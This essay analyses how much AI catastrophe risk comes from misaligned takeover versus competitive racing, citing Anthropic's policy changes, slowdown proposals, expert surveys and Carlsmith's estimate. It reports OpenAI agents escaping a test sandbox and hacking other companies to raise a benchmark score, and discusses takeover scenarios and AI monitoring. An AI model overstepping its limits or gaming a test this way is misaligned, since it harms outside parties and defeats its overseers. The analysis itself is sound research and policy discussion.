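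The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic replaced a fixed trigger for stopping with more flexible responses.

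Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes this remark alongside the policy, in which Anthropic warned that the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic had another motive besides competition, since a person who led the rewrite thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of public roadmaps and regular risk reports. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

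A lone pause can make the world less safe in the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues model, but not in the kind that Gan models. Anthropic's argument also assumes that a company needs to be near the front to do the most useful safety research. If that is true, pausing has a drawback that both models leave out. But Anthropic has a motive to believe this assumption, because it wants to be near the front.

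### The calls for a common slowdown

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

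A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* and noted that senior executives had signed.

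The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to arrange a slowdown if one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI predicted that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to slow it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September, that the time had come to slow down. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the July incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked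 machines.

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Any company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to doing it immediately. The second is to limit the speed of progress, which requires the industry to coordinate and governments to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

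Both of the essay's reasons concern losing control of AI systems, but much of its remedy concerns competition. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's critique. It does not support attributing a larger share of the risk to structural pathways, because the essay says little about catastrophes that could happen without a rogue system.

Three competitors backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI developer, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord that Gan expected to do little. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called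 it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that by October the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law and outlined five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that the government could block training or releases, and that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

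Other leaders made separate proposals that day, moving in the same direction as Amodei but without all agreeing to the same rules. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that industry leaders shape the rules to benefit themselves. Sacks argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making many small custom models could not. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but the number that would have to pay depends on which models the law covers. Amodei wrote about the most advanced models,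 known as "frontier" models. A high threshold for coverage would spare a startup that adapts a small model. It would also leave out the downloadable models that VandeHei and Allen say worry many safety advocates because users can remove the safeguards.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline companies through product liability. Liability would change every developer's incentives at once, so it would also address structural causes. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company much less when the possible damage is many times what it owns, and not at all if nobody would survive to sue. Sacks may consider this a minor drawback, because he told an interviewer for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

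### Whether rivals leave companies a choice

A company that says its rivals prevent it from slowing down may be right, or it may be excusing something it wants to do anyway. A company that really felt trapped would welcome rules that also restricted it and would show restraint where it had little to lose, while one looking for an excuse would prefer rules it did not expect to be adopted, or rules that hurt others more.

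Some evidence fits the less flattering reading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. A speed limit for every company might protect the leader, because nobody could overtake it by rushing, but it might also let followers catch up while the leader waited.

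The timing also suited the companies. Berkowitz suggested that by September, publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Supporting a slowdown also committed the companies to very little at first, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

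In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was another bid for regulatory capture. By the end of November, Anthropic had partly met this challenge. It had postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

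These steps suggest that some restraint is possible despite competition. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, citing competitors' rapid progress. Nine months later, it delayed its next model even though competitors had not stopped. The day before that announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini model to AI helping to improve itself. Still, choosing to delay for six weeks is very different from promising to stop for as long as safety requires.

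Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. Under its other new rule, Anthropic alone waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei proposed that the whole industry wait about four to six times as long. This behavior would fit a company that feared being overtaken, but also one that wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Anthropic said it might lengthen both the training delay and the 14-day wait. Doing so while its rivals drew level would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

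OpenAI also paused training voluntarily, though after things had gone wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and shifted resources to safety. In September it paused again, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". After an embarrassing incident, carrying on as before also hurts the company, so these pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's of how much a company will give up for safety when nobody is forcing it to act.

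The New York Times reported, as Basu notes, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If they did so because they feared falling behind, the hacking had a structural cause. But they might also have judged the warnings mistaken or been careless, and, as with the Uber crash, the motive is harder to establish than the decision itself.

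Amodei thinks that competition can also make companies more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, one company can change the behaviour of others, contrary to the 2019 claim. However, the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and the mechanism should work best for practices that recruits notice and that cost little. Amodei also concedes that the mechanism is strongest when the careful company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

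A dispute with the American military shows how easily a rival can undo one company's refusal. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The avalanche comparison fits well here because the customer can go to the next supplier. But nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the pressure too, and a customer cannot switch if enough suppliers refuse.

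Governments have more power than companies to act alone, and the United States used that power in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these interventions as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order issued that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

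The government restrained two competitors within weeks and did not need China's agreement to do it. A government can therefore slow companies down even when they cannot coordinate a slowdown themselves. The obstacle within the United States is largely political. In September Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, though he had agreed with President Xi Jinping that same week to share information on AI dangers. Going nineteen days without two models was also a small sacrifice, so it is little evidence of whether a government would accept a slowdown long enough to lose its lead.

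The companies' conduct doesn't completely fit either the view that competition traps them or the view that they use it as an excuse. They have been able to wait for weeks, and sometimes have, but none has yet shown that it would wait long enough to lose its place. Voluntary promises are unreliable either way. A law that covers all the companies would release them if they are trapped. It would also remove the excuse if they are making one, though in that case it would be a mistake to let them write the law.

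### AI's effect on security, users and work

Evidence has also begun to appear of the other influence Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, that of AI on the conditions in which people live and compete. One of their examples was that AI might favour attackers in cyberspace. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are supposed to protect private data for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. The discovery means that governments and companies have to plan for the possibility that AI will weaken a protection they all rely on.

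Gradual disempowerment would show up in more ordinary places, and in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of it in about 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. One of the team, Raymond Douglas, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit. The researchers used AI to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages, and looked for three ways a conversation could reduce a person's control over their own life. Claude might encourage false beliefs, for instance by confirming a user's theory that others are persecuting them. It might make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring a partner abusive. Or it might write an important personal message that the user then sends word for word.

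The researchers found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Rates also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not determine why.

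Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Like El and Zou's results, this is a warning sign for any company that trains its models on user approval. But users who appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts tended to rate those conversations worse than average, and some expressed regret.

The study measured potential rather than actual effects, because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. It also did not compare Claude with the friends, websites or horoscopes that people might have consulted instead. More importantly, it examined individuals, who can close the program or ask someone else, rather than the collective loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A person who lets Claude write a difficult message has lost some independence, but can still vote, earn a wage and stop using Claude.

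Wages matter more for that scenario, in which institutions stop needing human labour. Young workers are a natural group to examine because companies can replace beginners simply by not hiring them. Results from three countries differ.

| Country | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement* | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers |
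| France | Banque de France (2026), *Generative AI* | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada | Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

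The American gap is a large difference between groups, but it does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of the jobs. Other changes that hit exposed occupations harder, such as a slump in technology hiring, could account for part of it. The Canadian result gives some support to that possibility, because AI is unlikely to explain why young people also found fewer jobs in work it barely affects. The French figures are compatible with an early effect of AI. A company that stops recruiting shrinks only as its staff leave, so hiring can fall well before headcount does.

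Even if AI caused the whole American gap, employers would still need most of their workers. A sustained fall in workers' share of national income would be more direct evidence of gradual disempowerment than weak hiring in one age group. Voters might still be able to tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds, but only while they retain political power.

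## How researchers divide the risk when asked

None of this evidence gives a probability of catastrophe, so anyone who divides the total risk has to rely on judgement. Two surveys have collected such judgements from groups of researchers, and several individuals have published their own. These judgements give a fair idea of how much weight people in the field put on misaligned takeover, but the numbers are hard to compare because the possibilities are divided in such different ways.

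### Safety and governance researchers in 2020

In August 2020, two years before he published his doubts about structural shares, Sam Clarke ran a survey with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The blogger Scott Alexander described some further results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median respondent thought there was about a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, but answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

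Clarke and colleagues then asked respondents to suppose that such a catastrophe had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it.

| Scenario | What happens | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misaligned takeover |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control | Misaligned takeover |
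| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Disputed |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI | Mostly structural pathway |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Misuse |

The median answer for each of the five listed scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was higher, at 20%, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up.

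Clarke and colleagues also added up each person's answers for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, and the median total was 50%. One of those three is the slow failure from the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which competition keeps companies and states pursuing measurable goals. Clarke and colleagues limited this scenario to cases where neither kind of outright takeover also occurs. Someone could reasonably classify it as mild misalignment or as a mainly structural problem.

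Respondents gave each of the five scenarios an average of between 15% and 18%, so the two outright takeovers together received 30% to 36%. The structural share is 15% to 18% if only war counts, and about twice that if the slow failure counts too. Even the lower figure may be a little high, because a government might start the war out of ambition rather than fear. But some of the 25% that respondents gave on average to other scenarios may also be structural. Dividing the invented 20% estimate in line with these averages would give takeover 6 or 7 percentage points instead of 15.

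Few respondents held this balanced view themselves. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Depending on the scenario, answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points. That average would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

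The field had apparently been more worried about a single superintelligence before, since 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario after their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that these respondents may have come to think some other catastrophe would probably happen first, without finding the scenario itself less plausible.

The result also depends on who answered. Alexander noticed that people in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical researchers about AI that pursues the wrong goals. He read the difference from the graphs as roughly 10% against 15%. A survey with more technical researchers would therefore probably have given takeover a somewhat higher average. The wording may also have mattered. "Due to AI" covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including a nuclear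 war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count such cases, and Clarke and colleagues agreed that they should have made this clearer. The list of options, three of them about misaligned AI, may have influenced the answers too.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned a larger and wider group of 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at leading AI companies. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed them all.

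The experts considered 24 risks, but each estimated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable but less tangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a future in which governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which they take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

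| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

No category stands out here, including misalignment. The 95% intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap, so the order of the rows means little.

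Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures, and three of them were power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The experts apparently expected these measures to do more about racing than about concentrated wealth and power. One expert wrote that this concentration reinforces itself because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

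The experts estimated each risk separately, and a single disaster could count under several, so these percentages are not shares of a total. Assuming no new measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180%. Suppose a company in a race releases an untested system, which copies itself and shuts down power grids in pursuit of its own goals. This is misalignment, but it also falls under competitive dynamics, which Saeri and colleagues define as racing that makes unsafe releases more likely. It also falls under dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions.

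Most of these catastrophes would not be existential. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, enough to meet the threshold. The estimates depend heavily on that threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A low threshold probably also favours structural risks over takeover, because mass unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without endangering humanity's future, whereas a successful takeover almost certainly would endanger it. Someone could therefore accept every figure in the table and still attribute most existential risk to misaligned AI.

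The experts also didn't all estimate every risk. The figure for power centralization comes from the 80 experts who know that subject, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own area. The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists consider concentrated power and racing to be serious dangers over the next five years, but it can't show how they would divide the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

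### Allocations by individual authors

The best-known table of existential risks is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He gave unaligned AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. Unaligned AI is the table's only entry for AI and makes up about 60% of the total. A catastrophe from AI misuse or a structural pathway would have to fit under another heading, such as "unforeseen" (1 in 30) or "other" (1 in 50) risks from human activity.

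Ord made these estimates to compare AI with asteroids and pandemics, not to divide AI risk into kinds, though they look like an example of the narrow division. He also discussed war between great powers as a "risk factor", something that makes many other catastrophes more likely, which is close to the structural perspective. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that he had to finish the book's text long before publication, so the estimates reflect the state of the risks in about 2019, the year of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay.

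Some estimates, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, cover only takeover, so they don't show its share of the total risk. Christiano, who wrote two of the survey's five scenarios, gave a fuller breakdown in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* charts. He thought there was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 22 of those percentage points, and mass death from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for another 9. The remaining 15 covered failures during a period of very fast change, such as "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

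Christiano, one of the most influential writers on takeover, therefore attributed slightly less than half of the risk to it. It is impossible to say how much of the other 24 points is structural. Terrorism is misuse, but a dystopia could be the work of a dictator or of nobody in particular. Christiano had also thought much less about this part of the risk. He warned readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over was really related to his job. The remaining 7 points of takeover risk came from later systems that AI itself would build.

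Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web stories, puts more weight on a gradual route than anyone else here who gives figures. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI. He attributed 35 points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with human-level general abilities. He attributed the other 50 to "industrial dehumanization", in which industries that serve machines, such as mining and freight, grow while those that serve people, such as health care and farming, decline. People would eventually die from pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict.

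Critch's explanation has changed since 2021. He now expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power by doing so. Some of them would care only about their own goals or the near future. Others would dislike humanity, regard AI systems as its children, or think a technologically transformed future worth the sacrifice. Their AI could obey them perfectly, so better alignment with users would not help. His view goes further than that of a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, who replied to Davidson that some leaders might knowingly bargain away control.

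It also makes the 50% harder to classify. A shortsighted executive responding to competition belongs in a structural pathway, but a person who uses AI because they want humanity to end is a bad actor. The evidence for such a high number is also weak. Critch concluded from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction. Even if he is right, that does not show that everyone else would let them cause it. Shulman's objection that governments would intervene applies here too.

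Critch's estimate illustrates a general problem with shares: a danger's share of the total risk can be a poor guide to how much safer the world would be without it. In a reply under the post, he explained that extinction from a loss of control counts towards the 35% for takeover, and that dehumanization covers only cases where no such loss has happened. Takeover comes earlier in his timeline, so its 35% includes some worlds in which dehumanization would otherwise have killed everyone later. Among the 65% of worlds that avoid takeover, the 50 points of dehumanization amount to a 77% chance of extinction. If researchers eliminated takeover and the worlds they saved were like the others, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%, even though takeover's share of it is 41%. Eliminating dehumanization would reduce the total to 35%.

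In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson disagrees with Critch about how likely everyone is to be disempowered, but his rough guess does not weight takeover especially heavily. If misalignment and extreme concentration of power are each ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone, misalignment accounts for just under half of the combined risk from the three.

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published the most recent division of the risk in a blog post, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He gave no numbers, but sorted bad outcomes into five overlapping families: misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of power to authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. He guessed that if the arrival of human-level AI went very badly, it would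 be through a hot mess. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he used the First World War as his precedent.

In Barak's example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government stops the public release of new models. Only the companies and the security services can now use the best systems. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The story includes a bad actor and a few misbehaving models, but the damage they do is limited, and it leads to war because of fear and rivalry.

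Barak considered takeover less likely because current models may cheat or ignore obvious limits in order to finish a task, but they do not generally pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. He called this "bounded misalignment" and argued that it lets developers use AI systems to monitor one another, since the monitors have no shared agenda. He did not rule out that more capable models would start scheming, but he expected to see warning signs.

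Eight days after the essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed the July hacking incident. Its agents were only trying to get a better test score, so their conduct fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment. The incident also shows how much damage that kind of misalignment can do, a possibility he had acknowledged. People who already feared takeover could reasonably count it as one of the warning signs.

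His conclusion is also easier to reach than a claim about existential catastrophe. He asked what could go very badly for the United States or humanity, which includes many outcomes that people could recover from. And he described the hot mess as a catch-all for "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it covers any catastrophe with several causes.

### How common the heavy weighting is

| Source | What the figures divide | Misaligned takeover | Misuse | Structural pathways |
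|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential risk from all causes over a century, 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | No entry for AI | No entry for AI |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 (means) | An AI catastrophe assumed to have happened | 30–36% | 15–18% | War, 15–18%; the slow failure would add the same again |
| Christiano, 2023 | A 46% chance of irreversible failure | 22% | Terrorism, within the 9% for other mass death | War, within the same 9%, and part of the 15% for other failures |
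| Critch, 2024 | An 85% chance of extinction | 35% | No separate figure | 50%, though some of the people involved want extinction |
| Davidson, 2025 | Relative likelihoods only | 10 parts | Coups, within 10 parts for concentrated power | Unplanned oligarchy, within the same 10 parts, and 1 part for the disempowerment of everyone |
| Barak, 2026 | Very bad outcomes, without numbers | Possible, but not the best guess | Possible, but not the best guess | The best guess, as part of a mixture |

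Takeover is a large part of the risk in every row with numbers. It accounts for all of the risk explicitly attributed to AI in Ord's table, and for between about a third and a half in the other numerical rows. In the invented estimate, takeover accounts for 15 of the 20 points, a larger share than the average respondent gave it in 2020 and larger than in the figures Christiano, Critch and Davidson have published since.

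A researcher who assigns takeover a low share of the total risk may still consider it likely. Critch gives it a smaller share than Christiano does but a higher probability (35% compared with 22%), which is also more than three times Ord's. Critch accounts for structural pathways by giving a higher total risk.

The individual rows probably make the field look more balanced than it is, because people who publicly divide up the risk tend to think the parts other than superintelligence deserve attention. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who expect that outcome have little reason to estimate percentages for oligarchy or war. The 2020 survey has less of this problem because all its respondents were asked the same question, and some assigned 70% or more to a single superintelligence.

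But those respondents were outliers, and the survey found no majority for any one scenario. On this evidence, only some prominent authors and a minority of their colleagues in AI risk research put heavy weight on misaligned takeover. That could have changed since 2020, as AI systems are far more capable now. The Delphi study cannot settle whether it has, because it asked about much smaller catastrophes.

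## Competitive pressure inside estimates of misaligned takeover

Someone may think misaligned takeover is likely partly because they expect companies and governments to race. A reader can't tell this from a single percentage, so it helps to look at an estimate with published steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for a takeover by 2070 into six premises and estimated how likely each one was if the earlier ones were true. He was then at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk among other causes.

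The premises are about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what it could do with more power.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
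|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
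| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total. But being certain of the first two premises would have raised the original total only to 9.9%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one of premises 3 to 5.

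He did not think the numbers were precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. His reasons for the numbers are more useful here because they show how much he relied on competition.

### Where rivalry enters the argument

Carlsmith does not mention competition in any of the six premises, although premise 2 is about incentives. He based that premise mainly on usefulness, because many valuable tasks seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider situation. He also expected slow human overseers to hold the systems back, which would create pressure to automate more completely. Even a company with no rivals would feel some of that pressure, because overseers cost money.

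Competition matters more in premise 3, because that premise concerns systems that "look attractive to deploy". If developers can't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, they probably won't sell many. The dangerous system is one that does valuable work in tests and seeks power later. Some developers would deploy it because they misjudged it, and others would knowingly accept the risk. Carlsmith gave "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" as one reason for accepting it.

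He illustrated the temptation with a story about chimpanzees genetically engineered to be smarter than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns, but some would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. People who refuse to use the chimps lose elections and fall behind their business and military rivals. So more and more people use them, which gives the chimps more opportunities to seize power.

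For premise 4, Carlsmith described two pressures that are easy to confuse. One is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Carbon emissions are similar, though the comparison is imperfect because a takeover would also harm the people who deployed the system, perhaps immediately. Even so, each deployment might add very little risk, and many small risks add up. This pressure doesn't require a race, since a monopolist could also risk other people's lives.

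The other pressure is rivalry, which leads developers to cut alignment work short to keep up with one another. The danger also grows with the number of developers. Carlsmith compared this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the first developer to deploy a system may be the one that most underestimated its dangers. He expected less responsible developers to go ahead and put "pressure on others to do the same, or get left behind".

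Premise 5 depends on whether people can correct the problem once it has done serious damage. Most governments would notice a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But Carlsmith thought some developers might carry on even if all the cautious ones knew their systems were prone to seeking power. People might also try to use aligned AI to contain misaligned AI, but a large alignment tax would put them at a disadvantage.

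Carlsmith also gave reasons for optimism. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but they don't generally compete by abandoning safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers prevent it. Countries have also held back from human cloning and from using nuclear weapons as widely as he would have predicted in 1950. His estimates of 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 therefore include a guess about how well people will coordinate. Someone who expects much more or much less coordination than he did would need different numbers, even if they agreed with him about the technology.

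### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Carlsmith did not estimate how far the risk would fall if nobody raced, so the reduced figures here are invented. Suppose an enforceable agreement removed the pressure to deploy early. Developers would respond to warnings sooner, and the probability of premise 4 would fall from 65% to 35%. Governments would have more time to contain a failure, so premise 5 would fall from 40% to 25%. With the other premises unchanged, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.7%.

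Ending the race would thus remove two thirds of the risk. Aligning every APS system would remove all of it, because every scenario in the estimate involves a system that seeks power in unintended ways. If each cause is held responsible for the risk that removing it would eliminate, the shares for competition and misalignment add up to 167%.

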